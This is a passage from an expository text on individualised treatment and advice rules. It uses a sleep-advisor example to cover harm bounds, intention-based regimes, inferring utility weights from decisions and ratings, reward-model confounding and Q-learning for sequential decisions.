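The traits predicted employment only weakly, so the intervals remained wide. The lower bound also includes harm only when the programme worsens the average outcome for some group of people with the same recorded traits. If a programme helps every such group on average, the lower bound is zero, even if the programme harms many people within each group.

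Outcomes on a scale can leave even more uncertainty. Suppose sleep scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under both kinds of advice. The schedule might change nobody's score, or it might slightly lower nearly everyone's and greatly raise a few people's. Zhang and Richardson (2025) work out the bounds for such outcomes in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* and show that widely used earlier bounds were looser than necessary when the outcome takes only separate values, such as a rating from 1 to 5.

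### Should advice depend on the share harmed?

The share of people an action helps minus the share it harms equals its average effect. So if a gain and a loss count equally, the average effect is enough to identify the best action. The share harmed can change the advice only if causing a loss counts for more than failing to bring about an equal gain.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that patients need to know about harm that averages hide. They imagine a trial of a pain-relieving drug in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl think that everyone would welcome the drug in the first case, but that patients who can bear the pain would avoid it in the second.

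Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, hold that a decision needs only the probability of each outcome under each action. By that reasoning, patients should find the drug equally attractive in both cases, because it relieves their pain and their risk of dying is 10% whether or not they take it.

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose to take it, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who take it and among those who don't. These records are confounded, but combining them with the trial shows how many men the drug helps and harms:

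1. Out of 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of them survive. According to the trial, only 49 would survive if all 100 took it, so the 30 who avoid it would all die on it.
2. Of those 30 men, 21 survive without the drug, so it would have killed them.
3. According to the trial, only 21 would survive if nobody took the drug. The 21 surviving avoiders already account for all of them, so the 70 men who choose the drug would all die without it. It saves 49 of them.

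The drug thus benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Women have the same results in the trial but different survival rates outside it, and by the same reasoning the drug benefits 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, while men face a difficult decision.

Dawid and Senn test a cautious rule on the men that gives the drug only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, the rule withholds the drug, and 21 men in 100 survive instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. The result depends on the ratio, because a rule that required only twice as much benefit as harm would give the men the drug.

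Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say they promote neither approach but raise problems with counting harm separately. When the outcome is death, a rule that gives extra weight to harm will generally lead to more deaths than one that doesn't. Nobody can check afterwards whether a particular patient was harmed in this sense, or therefore audit the rule by its own standard. Medical ethics also doesn't clearly require such a rule. If two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either is normally giving proper care, even though some patients would have done better on the other.

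The case of the men has a simpler solution. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), the deciding trait is what each man would choose. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among men who want it and lowers survival from 70% to 0% among men who don't. If doctors ask each man and do as he wishes, 70 in 100 survive. Under both Dawid and Senn's approach and the cautious rule, doctors would do the same once they knew the man's intention. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general in one respect. If the combined data show that a treatment harms some individuals, they also show that it is worse on average either for people who would choose it or for people who wouldn't.

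The calculation assumes that the men in the trial resemble those outside it, both in how they respond to the drug and in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn consider this highly implausible in practice. The example also relies on figures that make some outcomes certain. Without such figures, the data give only a range for the share of men harmed, and critics have argued that a rule based on harm is then mostly uninformative.

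Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answer that a decision may need only an upper bound. With an average effect of 28 percentage points, the benefit is more than three times the harm whenever the harm is below 14%. The trial alone allows harm of up to 21%, which is too high to settle the decision. But Dawid and Senn give another set of records for the same trial, which limit the harm to at most 12%, so even the cautious rule recommends the drug.

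Watson and Beckers also study a case where the data are consistent with harm of up to 16%. The limit falls to 11.5% if they assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, whatever their hidden traits. Data can refute this assumption but can't confirm it. Mueller and Pearl's figures for men do refute it, because more men survive when they choose for themselves than when everyone takes the drug.

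Counting harm also becomes odd if outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of sleeping well under either kind of advice, and the two outcomes are independent. Switching advice then counts as harming this person with probability 25%, even though their chance of sleeping well stays the same.

For the sleep advisor, extra weight on harm is hard to justify when both kinds of advice are new to the user. Adding that weight requires treating one kind as the default, and the choice of default can change the recommendation. If relaxation is the default, the cautious rule recommends the schedule to a day worker only if the chance of harm is below 10%, and the data are consistent with anything from 0 to 40%. If the schedule is the default, the rule keeps it. A user who already sleeps fairly well and dreads making things worse has a better reason to give harm extra weight, but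 the advisor would have to learn this about the user's aims.

### Using the person's own intention

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, turn the idea of asking people what they would choose into a general method. Their *superoptimal regime* treats the action a person intends to take as one more trait. For someone with traits l who intends action a′, it recommends the action a with the highest

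E[Y(a) | A = a′, X = l].

An experiment can measure this directly if it records each participant's intention before assigning the advice. Ordinary experiments don't, but an analyst can combine their results with records of free choices from the same population. For an action a that the person does not intend,

E[Y(a) | A = a′] = (E[Y(a)] − E[Y | A = a] · P(A = a)) / P(A = a′),

calculated separately for each set of traits. The experiment supplies E[Y(a)], and the records supply the rest.

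Suppose half of each work group would choose the schedule. In the records, 55% of the shift workers who choose it sleep well, as do 65% of those who choose relaxation. The experiment shows that 30% of all shift workers would sleep well on the schedule. Among those who prefer relaxation, the share who would sleep well on the schedule is therefore (30 − 55 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 5%. The other entries below come from the same calculation, with 65% and 45% of day workers sleeping well on the advice they chose.

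| Group and intention | Sleep well under the schedule | Sleep well under relaxation | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers who want the schedule | 65% | 35% | Schedule |
| Day workers who want relaxation | 55% | 45% | Schedule |
| Shift workers who want the schedule | 55% | 35% | Schedule |
| Shift workers who want relaxation | 5% | 65% | Relaxation |

In this example, shift workers know something the records lack, such as whether their rota allows a fixed bedtime, so the advisor should defer to them. It should recommend the schedule to day workers whatever they prefer. Under this combined rule, 60% of the population sleep well, compared with 57% if everyone follows their own preference and 56% under the best rule based on work pattern alone.

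Stensrud and colleagues prove that the combined rule does at least as well, on average, as both the best rule without intentions and the person's own choice. It improves on the best rule without intentions only if people's choices reflect something relevant that the records omit, and not always then. In the earlier example, the hidden confounder, motivation, adds 40 points under both kinds of advice, so knowing who is motivated wouldn't change what to recommend.

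For some groups, the best advice may even be the opposite of what people intend. Stensrud and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed that women sent to prestigious maternity wards died more often of childbed fever. Doctors there came from autopsies without washing their hands. Reversing the usual choice of ward would have saved lives, though handwashing was a better solution.

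They also tested the method on records of 13,011 patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. They treated the doctor's decision whether to admit the patient within four hours as the intention, and used bed occupancy as an instrumental variable. Actual seven-day survival was 86%. They estimated that survival would be 93% under the best rule using age, sex and an organ failure score, and 97% under the rule that also used the doctor's intention. The 95% intervals were 40% to 100% and 77% to 100%, so the study does not establish that either rule would improve on the doctors' decisions.

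A chatbot could easily ask users what they plan to do before it gives advice. The answer is useful only if users form their intentions the way people in the records did. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may form intentions differently once they know that an algorithm uses their answer, or once they learn that their past choices were poor. A user who has followed the advisor's suggestions for a year may answer by repeating them.

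### Trying both kinds of advice on the same person

A person can also alternate between the two kinds of advice, which doctors call an *N-of-1 trial*. The advisor divides the coming weeks into pairs and randomly assigns one week of each pair to the schedule and the other to relaxation. The random order keeps a gradual change, such as sleep improving as summer ends, from consistently favouring one of them. The average difference over many pairs estimates the effect on this person.

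Holland's two assumptions, a stable effect and no carry-over, must still hold. Suppose the schedule raises a person's sleep score by 0.2 while they follow it, and half the gain lasts through the following week. If they alternate weekly between the schedule and relaxation, each relaxation week scores 0.1 too high, and the schedule appears to help by only 0.1. Adding a week between the two and ignoring its results would fix this if the gain had faded by then. Testing a habit that takes two months to form requires much longer periods, and some decisions, such as leaving a job, can't be repeated. Even a successful trial estimates a person's average response over many weeks, and their response next week may differ.

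If many people each do two such comparisons, the covariance between the first and second differences estimates how much true effects vary between people. In the earlier shrinkage example, true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise in each comparison had a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between a person's two differences would then be 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04, and it would take roughly 2,700 people to tell this apart from zero.

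Dawid and Senn describe a drug study that used this design. Each volunteer took each of two versions of a drug twice, so the researchers could check whether the difference in absorption varied between people. They found no evidence that it did, and the average difference across all volunteers was a better estimate of each person's difference than that person's own measurements. Dawid and Senn call drug absorption an extreme case, and the effects of advice may vary more.

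Ordinary records sometimes allow a weaker version of the same comparison, because they follow people before and after a change. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (Callaway, 2020) uses such records to study American workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. In 2011 they earned on average 34% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Under standard bounds, the share who earned more than they would have otherwise could be anywhere from 0% to 81%.

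Callaway narrowed this range by assuming that, without job losses, workers' earnings in one period would have been related to their earnings in the next as they had been before. Data from two earlier periods show how much workers' positions in the earnings distribution normally change. Under the assumption, this pattern relates workers' earlier earnings to what they would have earned in 2011 had they kept their jobs. The records also show how those earlier earnings relate to what the workers actually earned after losing their jobs. Together, these relationships imply that at least 10% of the workers earned more than they would have otherwise, although the records can't identify all of them.

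## Inferring how each person weighs competing outcomes

Suppose the designers of the sleep advisor have estimated its effects as well as their records allow. For a day worker with a family, the schedule raises the chance of sleeping well by 0.20. Early bedtimes also reduce the share of evenings this person spends with the family by 0.15, or about one evening a week. Whether the schedule is good advice now depends on the person's utility weights. If ω is the weight on sleep and 1 − ω is the weight on family evenings, the schedule is better when

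0.20 · ω > 0.15 · (1 − ω),

which means when ω is above 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

The borderline weight depends on the units. If the designers counted evenings per week instead of the share of evenings, the loss would be 1.05 and the borderline weight would be 0.84, although the person's values would be the same. Weights from two studies are therefore comparable only if both measured the outcomes in the same way.

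If a well-informed person chooses the schedule, their weight is above 0.43, but it could be 0.5 or 0.95. Choices are even harder to interpret when people are misinformed. Suppose someone with a weight of 0.6 wrongly expects the schedule to raise the chance of sleeping well by only 0.05. Given that belief, the borderline is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, so this person turns the schedule down. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true effects will conclude that the weight is below 0.43. An advisor that relied on this conclusion would recommend relaxation, even though the person would choose the schedule if they knew how well it works.

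### Learning weights from doctors' decisions

Choices reveal more about how people weigh outcomes when those people face different trade-offs. The table describes four groups of 100 patients who, for simplicity, all place the same weight on sleep.

| Group | Gain in sleep | Loss of evenings | Schedule is better if the weight exceeds | Doctors chose the schedule for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 80% |
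| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 80% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 20% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 20% |

If the weight is between 0.43 and 0.60, the schedule is better for groups A and B and relaxation is better for C and D, so the doctors chose well for 80% of patients. That figure falls to 65% if the weight is in either neighbouring range, and to 50% if it is below 0.25 or above 0.75. If doctors usually choose well, a weight between 0.43 and 0.60 best explains their choices.

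In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, Luckett, Laber and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical method. It is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an expert's objective from the expert's decisions. The records contain each patient's traits x, the action A and two outcomes, Y and Z, coded so that higher is better. The method has four steps:

1. Fit two outcome models, Q_Y(x, a) and Q_Z(x, a), which predict each outcome from a patient's traits and the action.
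2. Let the weight depend on traits through ω(x; θ) = σ(xᵀθ), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For any θ, the rule d_θ recommends the action with the highest predicted utility, which is the prediction for Y multiplied by ω plus the prediction for Z multiplied by 1 − ω.
3. Assume that the doctor picks this action with probability σ(xᵀβ), so that doctors can choose better for some kinds of patients than for others.
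4. Find the θ and β that make the recorded decisions most likely, by maximizing

L(θ, β) = Π exp[xᵢᵀβ · 1{Aᵢ = d_θ(xᵢ)}] / (1 + exp(xᵢᵀβ)).

A patient whose doctor did what d_θ recommends contributes σ(xᵀβ) to this product, and any other patient contributes 1 − σ(xᵀβ). The product is a *pseudo-likelihood*, because d_θ relies on estimated outcome models instead of the true ones.

A tiny change in θ usually doesn't change anyone's recommendation, so L changes in jumps, and search methods that follow its slope don't work. With one weight for everyone, the analyst tries each value on a grid from 0 to 1, estimates β by logistic regression each time, and keeps the pair with the highest L. When the weight depends on several traits, the grid would be too large, so the program takes a random walk instead. It makes small random changes to θ, accepts every change that raises L and some that lower it,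 and keeps the θ with the highest L it found.

The method estimates one weight for each set of recorded traits. The choir singer and a neighbour with identical traits would get the same weight, even though only one of them sings in a choir. If doctors respond to such unrecorded values, those values can also bias the outcome models. People who care about their evenings may both avoid the schedule and keep more of their evenings free whatever they choose, which makes the unrecorded value a confounder.

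### Good enough to reveal values, poor enough to improve on

The method needs doctors to choose well enough to reveal what patients want, but if doctors always chose perfectly, patients would not need another advisor. Luckett and colleagues tested the range between these extremes with simulated patients who had five traits and shared one weight. With 500 patients, the learned rule recommended the wrong action to 4% of them when doctors chose well 60% of the time, and to 1% when doctors chose well 80% of the time. With 100 patients, the error rates were 12% and 3%. In the 12% case, estimating the weight worked slightly worse than ignoring the less important outcome.

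When weights varied with traits, the error rate was 10% with 100 patients and 5% with 500. In another simulation, Luckett and colleagues left out traits that strongly influence the weight. With 500 patients, this lowered the learned rule's average utility from 1.88 under the correct model to 1.73. The best possible rule averaged 2.10, and usual care only 0.67.

A separate test checks whether weights differ between patients. It detected large differences in only about a quarter of simulated datasets with 100 patients, but in at least 99% of those with 500. However, the simulations generously assumed that doctors chose well for about 92% of patients with average traits.

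Luckett and colleagues then applied the method to records from STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder. Antidepressants may relieve patients' depression but can trigger mania, so doctors have to weigh the possible relief against that risk. The analysis used the part of the study in which doctors chose the treatment themselves. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Rule | Depression score | Mania score | Average weight on depression | Doctors chose well |
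|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2.480 | 0.868 | – | – |
| One weight, one success rate for doctors | 2.336 | 0.857 | 0.04 | 43% |
| One weight, success rate varies | 2.324 | 0.838 | 0.04 | 44% |
| Both vary with patients' traits | 2.321 | 0.804 | 0.33 | 45% |

All three learned rules improved both scores in estimates on held-out patients. The most flexible rule raised utility by 8.3% over usual care, but this figure uses weights the method itself estimated, so it isn't evidence that patients would agree with those weights.

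The last column is also a problem for the premise. Suppose doctors had chosen the schedule for 80% of patients in all four sleep groups. A weight above 0.75 would explain this if doctors were right 80% of the time, but a weight below 0.25 would explain it equally well if they were right only 20% of the time, and the pseudo-likelihood would be the same. Luckett and colleagues prove that the data determine the weight if doctors' decisions are always better than a coin toss, and they also give weaker, more technical conditions. In the bipolar study, doctors' estimated success rate was below one half. For the model with a single success rate, this means doctors followed the recommendations implied by the estimated weight less often than they would have by tossing a coin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying to follow those recommendations.

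Other results also suggest that the data provide little information about the weights. In a second analysis, which balanced depression against side effects, the estimated weight on depression fell from 0.60 to 0.10 when the only change was to let doctors' success rate vary. The two rules improved utility by similar amounts, 5.2% and 5.7%. In the mania analysis, the test gave strong evidence that weights differ between patients, but the standard errors were too large to tell which traits matter. One of those traits was insurance, and if doctors prescribed less to uninsured patients because of the cost, the estimates would show this as a difference in what the patients valued or how well their doctors chose.

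A better check would compare doctors' decisions with what patients say they want. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a study designed to do this. Patients state their preferences about features of treatment, such as session length (five minutes or two hours) and monthly cost. The researchers then calculate how closely the doctor's recommendation matches those preferences.

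### Different explanations for the same choices

Real doctors may share a mistaken belief, which wouldn't average out over many patients as the simulated doctors' random mistakes do. Suppose the doctors of the four sleep groups all think the schedule improves sleep half as much as it does, and their patients have a weight of 0.65. These doctors will make the same choices as well-informed doctors whose patients have a weight of 0.48. Both will usually choose the schedule for groups A and B and relaxation for C and D. But with a weight of 0.65, the schedule is the better advice for group C. More records of the same kind can't show whether the doctors are mistaken or their patients have the lower weight.

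*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this result. Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. For example, a person may want to do exactly what they do, or may want the opposite and fail every time. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one. An analyst therefore needs assumptions or evidence about people's beliefs and mistakes, such as what they say they expect the schedule to do.

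Several objectives can explain a person's behaviour, even if the person makes no mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to every outcome. Skalse and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which objectives can't be distinguished using different kinds of data, and when the remaining ambiguity matters, which depends on how the objective will be used, as the sleep example shows.

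| Explanations that fit the same choices | Does the advice differ? |
|---|---|
| The same utilities, doubled or raised by a constant | No |
| A weight of 0.45 or 0.58 in the four groups | Not for these groups, but it does for a new patient whose borderline is 0.50 |
| A weight of 0.65 with the false belief, or 0.48 with correct beliefs | Yes, for group C |

People's values may also not fit a weighted sum. For example, losing a second evening a week may hurt more than losing the first. *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Butler, Laber and colleagues, 2018) proves that a weighted sum can still reproduce the best rule when there are two actions and two outcomes, as long as the weight can vary with traits and the person always prefers an action that is better on both outcomes. This works because, when each action is better on one outcome,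 some weights favor the first action and others favor the second.

This doesn't extend to three actions. Suppose a relaxed version of the schedule raises the chance of sleeping well by 0.08 and costs one evening a fortnight, or 0.075 of all evenings. Whatever the weight, either the full schedule or no schedule scores higher. Someone who can easily spare one evening a fortnight but not one a week might reasonably choose the relaxed version, but an advisor that used a weighted sum would never suggest it.

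### When users write the prompts they judge

Developers who learn objectives from ratings of AI responses face the same difficulties. One ambiguity in these ratings is harmless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the scores would fit the ratings equally well if every response to a given prompt scored higher or lower by the same amount, and this shift never changes which response scores highest.

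Confounding is a more serious problem. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal model, a user's goal influences both the prompt they write and how they judge the responses. In their example, medical experts ask a chatbot about specialized topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to score jargon highly for everyone who asks about such topics, and the chatbot may then answer a frightened patient the same way.

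Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. The helpfulness raters mostly saw ordinary requests for help, while the harmlessness raters saw prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for how responses to each prompt would be judged under the other goal, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's goal in training, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%.

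They compared a simple model, which received the rater's goal as an extra input, with an *adversarial* one. The adversarial model scored responses separately for each goal, and its training discouraged it from encoding information about the rater's goal. The table shows how often each model predicted the rater's choice for new pairs of responses.

| Training prompts that matched the goal | Simple model, matching prompts | Simple model, other prompts | Adversarial model, matching prompts | Adversarial model, other prompts |
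|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The adversarial design helped as long as some raters had judged the other kind of prompt. When none had, it did slightly worse than the simple model on those prompts, because without overlap there was no evidence of what these raters would prefer. A developer who tested only on matching prompts would see accuracy rise and miss the failure. Both models were also given each rater's goal, which a real chatbot usually has to infer.

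A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked at utility weights directly. Their simulated raters gave a weight of 1/4 to truthfulness and 3/4 to following instructions. A pair of responses tells a model something about these weights only if one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the two qualities have a correlation of ρ and follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is

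1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 50% when ρ = 0 but only 14% when ρ = 0.9.

They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs and tested them on new pairs, some similar to the training data and some in which the two qualities conflicted. As the correlation between the qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on the similar pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on the conflicting pairs. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so this problem is likely to affect ordinary training data. An advisor needs the weights most when outcomes conflict, as sleep and company do for the singer.

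### Hidden context and personal reward models

When a reward model pools users with different goals, its ranking can also depend on which other responses the raters saw. This is because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, such a model ranks responses by Borda count, their average chance of beating the others. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer the reply recommending the schedule and 40% prefer the one recommending relaxation. Suppose the chatbot also writes a careless version of the relaxation reply. Everyone thinks it is worse than the good version, but shift workers still prefer it to the schedule.

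If raters compare every pair equally often, the schedule reply wins 60% of its comparisons. The good relaxation reply wins 40% of the time against the schedule and always against the careless version, for an average of 70%. The model now gives the good relaxation reply the highest score, although most users still prefer the schedule. Users' preferences have not changed, and none of them ranks the careless reply first.

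Personal reward models avoid this problem. One common design, which Bose and colleagues use in *LoRe* (2025), learns a few scoring functions from everyone's choices and gives each user u their own weights on them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · r₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · r_K(x, y).

A new user then needs to supply only enough choices to estimate K weights. The weighted sum has the same form as in the medical studies, but the functions r₁ to r_K describe qualities of a text, which may include tone, length or detail. We can't infer from a user's weight on detail how much sleep they would give up for an evening with their family.

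A user's choices may reveal little about their weights. Xu and colleagues' personal model had 100 labelled examples per user. If 100 pairs differed in two qualities with a correlation of 0.9, the formula for conflicting pairs implies that only about 14 would provide evidence about how the user weighs one against the other. A user who writes their own prompts may also never ask about the topic on which the advisor later needs their weights.

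Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting better data instead of relying on model design. Developers could show the same prompts to different kinds of users, generate pairs of responses that differ in only one quality, and ask raters to explain their choices. An explanation could show whether a user dislikes early nights or doubts that the schedule works.

### Asking people directly

An advisor can also ask about the trade-off directly: "Would you give up one evening a week with your family to raise your chance of sleeping well from 40% to 60%?" Someone who says yes has a weight above 0.43. If they say no when the improvement is only to 50%, their weight is below 0.60. Two answers give the same range for one person as 400 doctors' decisions gave for a whole group. Because the question states the effects, a mistaken belief about the schedule is less likely to distort the answer. But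 the answer is hypothetical, and people may misjudge how much they would miss evenings they have never had to give up.

Asking for a number is harder. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, say that patients can't feasibly choose the weights themselves without special training. Butler and colleagues therefore use a questionnaire with simple yes-or-no statements. They assume that each patient has a hidden preference H, and that the weight on the first outcome is Φ(H), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that a patient with preference h agrees with statement j is

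P(Wⱼ = 1 | H = h) = σ(β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼ · h).

The program estimates the β values from everyone's answers and then finds the h that best fits each patient's own answers. It combines the resulting weight with two outcome models, as in the method based on doctors' decisions, and recommends the action with the higher weighted sum. Kosorok and colleagues report a proof that, with enough patients and questions, this rule does as well as one based on everyone's true preference. With a fixed number of questions, it approaches the best rule based on those answers.

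Butler and colleagues applied the method to a trial of drugs for schizophrenia, using nine questions about patients' attitudes to medication. Newer drugs tended to be better for symptoms, while perphenazine, an older drug, tended to be better for side effects. Recommendations based on the weighted sum fell between those based on symptoms alone and those based on side effects alone.

The proof assumes that the model linking answers to preferences is correct, which is hard to check. Answers about attitudes can show that one patient cares more about side effects than another, but not how many side effects either would accept for a given relief of symptoms. The model infers that trade-off from the assumed distribution of H. If H has a standard normal distribution, for example, the weights Φ(H) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if every real patient cares mostly about symptoms. Asking patients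 about specific trade-offs would avoid this assumption.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, extend the questionnaire to more than two treatments and to answers on a scale. They repeat it at each decision because preferences may change. In one of their examples, a student with epilepsy at a city college might give up driving and accept a higher risk of seizures to stay alert, but might decide differently after moving to the suburbs.

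Designers can also avoid estimating an exact weight. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* suggests learning a separate rule for each of several weights, chosen by experts or from a patient survey, and using the rule whose weight is closest to the patient's. PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, also relies on patients' stated preferences. Designers can instead maximize one outcome while limiting the harm to another, for example by improving sleep as much as possible without people losing more than one evening a week on average. But *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) points out that choosing the limit implicitly chooses weights, and has many of the same pitfalls.

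Inferred weights can still help an advisor decide when to ask. The day worker's borderline weight is 0.43. If similar people have weights between 0.55 and 0.80, asking about the trade-off would probably not change the advice. If their weights run from 0.35 to 0.65, the answer could change it, and the advisor can describe both options and their effects and let the user choose. The singer's recorded traits don't include a choir, so even when a question seems unnecessary, the advisor should tell her that the schedule will take up some of her evenings.

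## Learning rules for advice given over time

So far the sleep advisor has given each person advice once. In practice, someone who still sleeps badly after a month may come back, and the advisor has to suggest something else. The best first piece of advice then depends on what the advisor can suggest later.

Suppose that in a new group of users, the schedule brings good sleep within four weeks for 50% and relaxation does so for 40%. With either advice, 90% of those who sleep well at four weeks still sleep well at the end. Those who sleep badly at four weeks can take an online course about sleep habits. The course works for 50% of the people relaxation didn't help, but for only 20% of those the schedule didn't help, perhaps because it requires more of the same discipline.

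| | Schedule first | Relaxation first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep well at four weeks | 50% | 40% |
| Sleep well at four weeks and at the end | 45% | 36% |
| Sleep badly at four weeks but well after the course | 10% | 30% |
| All who sleep well at the end | 55% | 66% |

Sleep at four weeks is a misleading surrogate here for sleep at the end. An advisor that always chose the step with the best immediate result would start with the schedule, and 11 fewer people in every 100 would sleep well at the end.

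### Regimes and their conditions

A treatment regime is a sequence of rules d = (d₁, …, d_K), one for each decision. Rule d_j takes a person's history H_j (the traits recorded and advice given so far) and returns the next action. "Start with relaxation, and after four weeks take the course if you still sleep badly" is a regime with two rules. The best regime has the highest value, E[Y(d)], where Y is the final outcome.

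Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, set out when data identify the best regime. Consistency and no interference carry over from single decisions. Overlap must now hold at every decision, for every history that can occur. The condition of no unmeasured confounding becomes *sequential ignorability*, also called sequential randomization: among people with the same recorded history, the next action is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In symbols,

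A_j ⫫ (all potential outcomes) | H_j, for every decision j.

Randomizing only the first decision does not ensure that the condition holds at later ones. Suppose an app assigns the first advice at random, but the people who later take the course are mostly those with an encouraging partner, who also helps them sleep. If the data don't include information about partners, the condition fails at the second decision, and the course looks more effective than it is.

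### Why a single regression fails

A single regression that predicts final sleep from the first advice, sleep at four weeks and the second step can lead to poor decisions for two reasons, according to Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues (2021) in *A scoping review of studies using observational data*. Both arise because sleep at four weeks is a confounder for the second decision and also a result of the first.

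One reason is that, as with coffee in the first sleep example, adjusting for four-week sleep removes part of the first advice's effect. Suppose the first advice mattered only through sleep at four weeks, and 90% of people who slept well at four weeks also slept well at the end, compared with 20% of the others. Starting with the schedule would raise the share sleeping well at four weeks by 10 points, and so raise final success by 0.1 × 70 = 7 points. A regression comparing people with the same four-week sleep would find no effect.

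The other reason is that adjusting can create a false difference. Suppose half the users have quiet bedrooms, which no one records and don't influence anyone's choice of advice. On the schedule, 80% of people with quiet bedrooms and 20% of the others sleep well at four weeks. On relaxation, the figures are 60% and 20%. Among those who still sleep badly, one in five schedule users has a quiet bedroom, compared with one in three relaxation users. In this group, the relaxation users will therefore do better later, even if the first advice has no lasting effect. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

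Omitting four-week sleep from the regression avoids both problems but leaves the second decision confounded, so analysts estimate the effects one decision at a time.

### Working backwards from the last decision

*Backward induction* starts with the last decision. Suppose people who sleep badly at four weeks can either take the course or carry on as before, and that carrying on works for 10% of them, whichever advice they started with.

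1. At the last decision, the course is better in both groups (20% against 10%, and 50% against 10%), so the rule is to recommend it to everyone who sleeps badly.
2. Each situation at four weeks gets the value of its best action: 0.9 for sleeping well, 0.2 for failing on the schedule and 0.5 for failing on relaxation.
3. The value of starting with the schedule is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. For relaxation it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, so the advisor should start with relaxation.

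The second step matters because people in the records often chose badly later. If only a quarter of those who slept badly took the course, 51% of people who started with the schedule would sleep well at the end, compared with 48% of those who started with relaxation. Comparing people by their first advice would then favour the schedule, because most of those whom relaxation did not help never tried the course.

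*Q-learning* does the same calculation with regression models, so it can handle histories with many traits. The function Q_j(h, a) is the mean final outcome for people with history h who take action a now and follow the best rules afterwards. Working from the last decision K to the first,

Q_K(h, a) = E[Y | H_K = h, A_K = a],

V_j(h) = the largest value of Q_j(h, a) over all actions a,

Q_{j−1}(h, a) = E[V_j(H_j) | H_{j−1} = h, A_{j−1} = a].

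Wang and Tom demonstrate this on simulated records of 500 people, modelled on HIV care. Doctors decide twice whether to treat each patient. Before each decision they measure the patient's CD4 count, a count of immune cells that the virus destroys, and the outcome is the final count. Because Wang and Tom wrote the simulation, they know the best regime: treat at the first decision if the count is below 250, and at the second if it is below 360. Q-learning proceeds as follows:

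1. Regress the final count on the patient's history and the second treatment. The estimated effect of treating is 479.88 − 1.54 × (second count), which is positive below 312, so the rule is to treat below 312.
2. Replace each patient's final count with the model's prediction for that patient under this rule.
3. Regress these predictions on the first count and the first treatment. The estimated effect is 167.13 − 0.82 × (first count), so the rule is to treat below 204.

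Both thresholds are too low. One simulated patient had a count of 331 at the second decision. The learned rule would leave this patient untreated, although treatment would raise the final count by 58.

The error arises because the regression fits a straight line to a relationship that bends at 360. In the simulation, going untreated at the second decision doesn't lower the final count if the current count is above 360, but lowers it by 2 points for every point below 360. More data doesn't correct the error, since the average thresholds over 1,000 simulated datasets were 198 and 319 with 500 patients and 199 and 319 with 1,000.

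Q-learning is prone to this problem because taking the largest value in step 2 makes the relationship in the earlier regression nonlinear, even when the last stage is perfectly linear. More flexible models can fit that relationship, but their rules are usually harder for people to read.

### What each method has to get right

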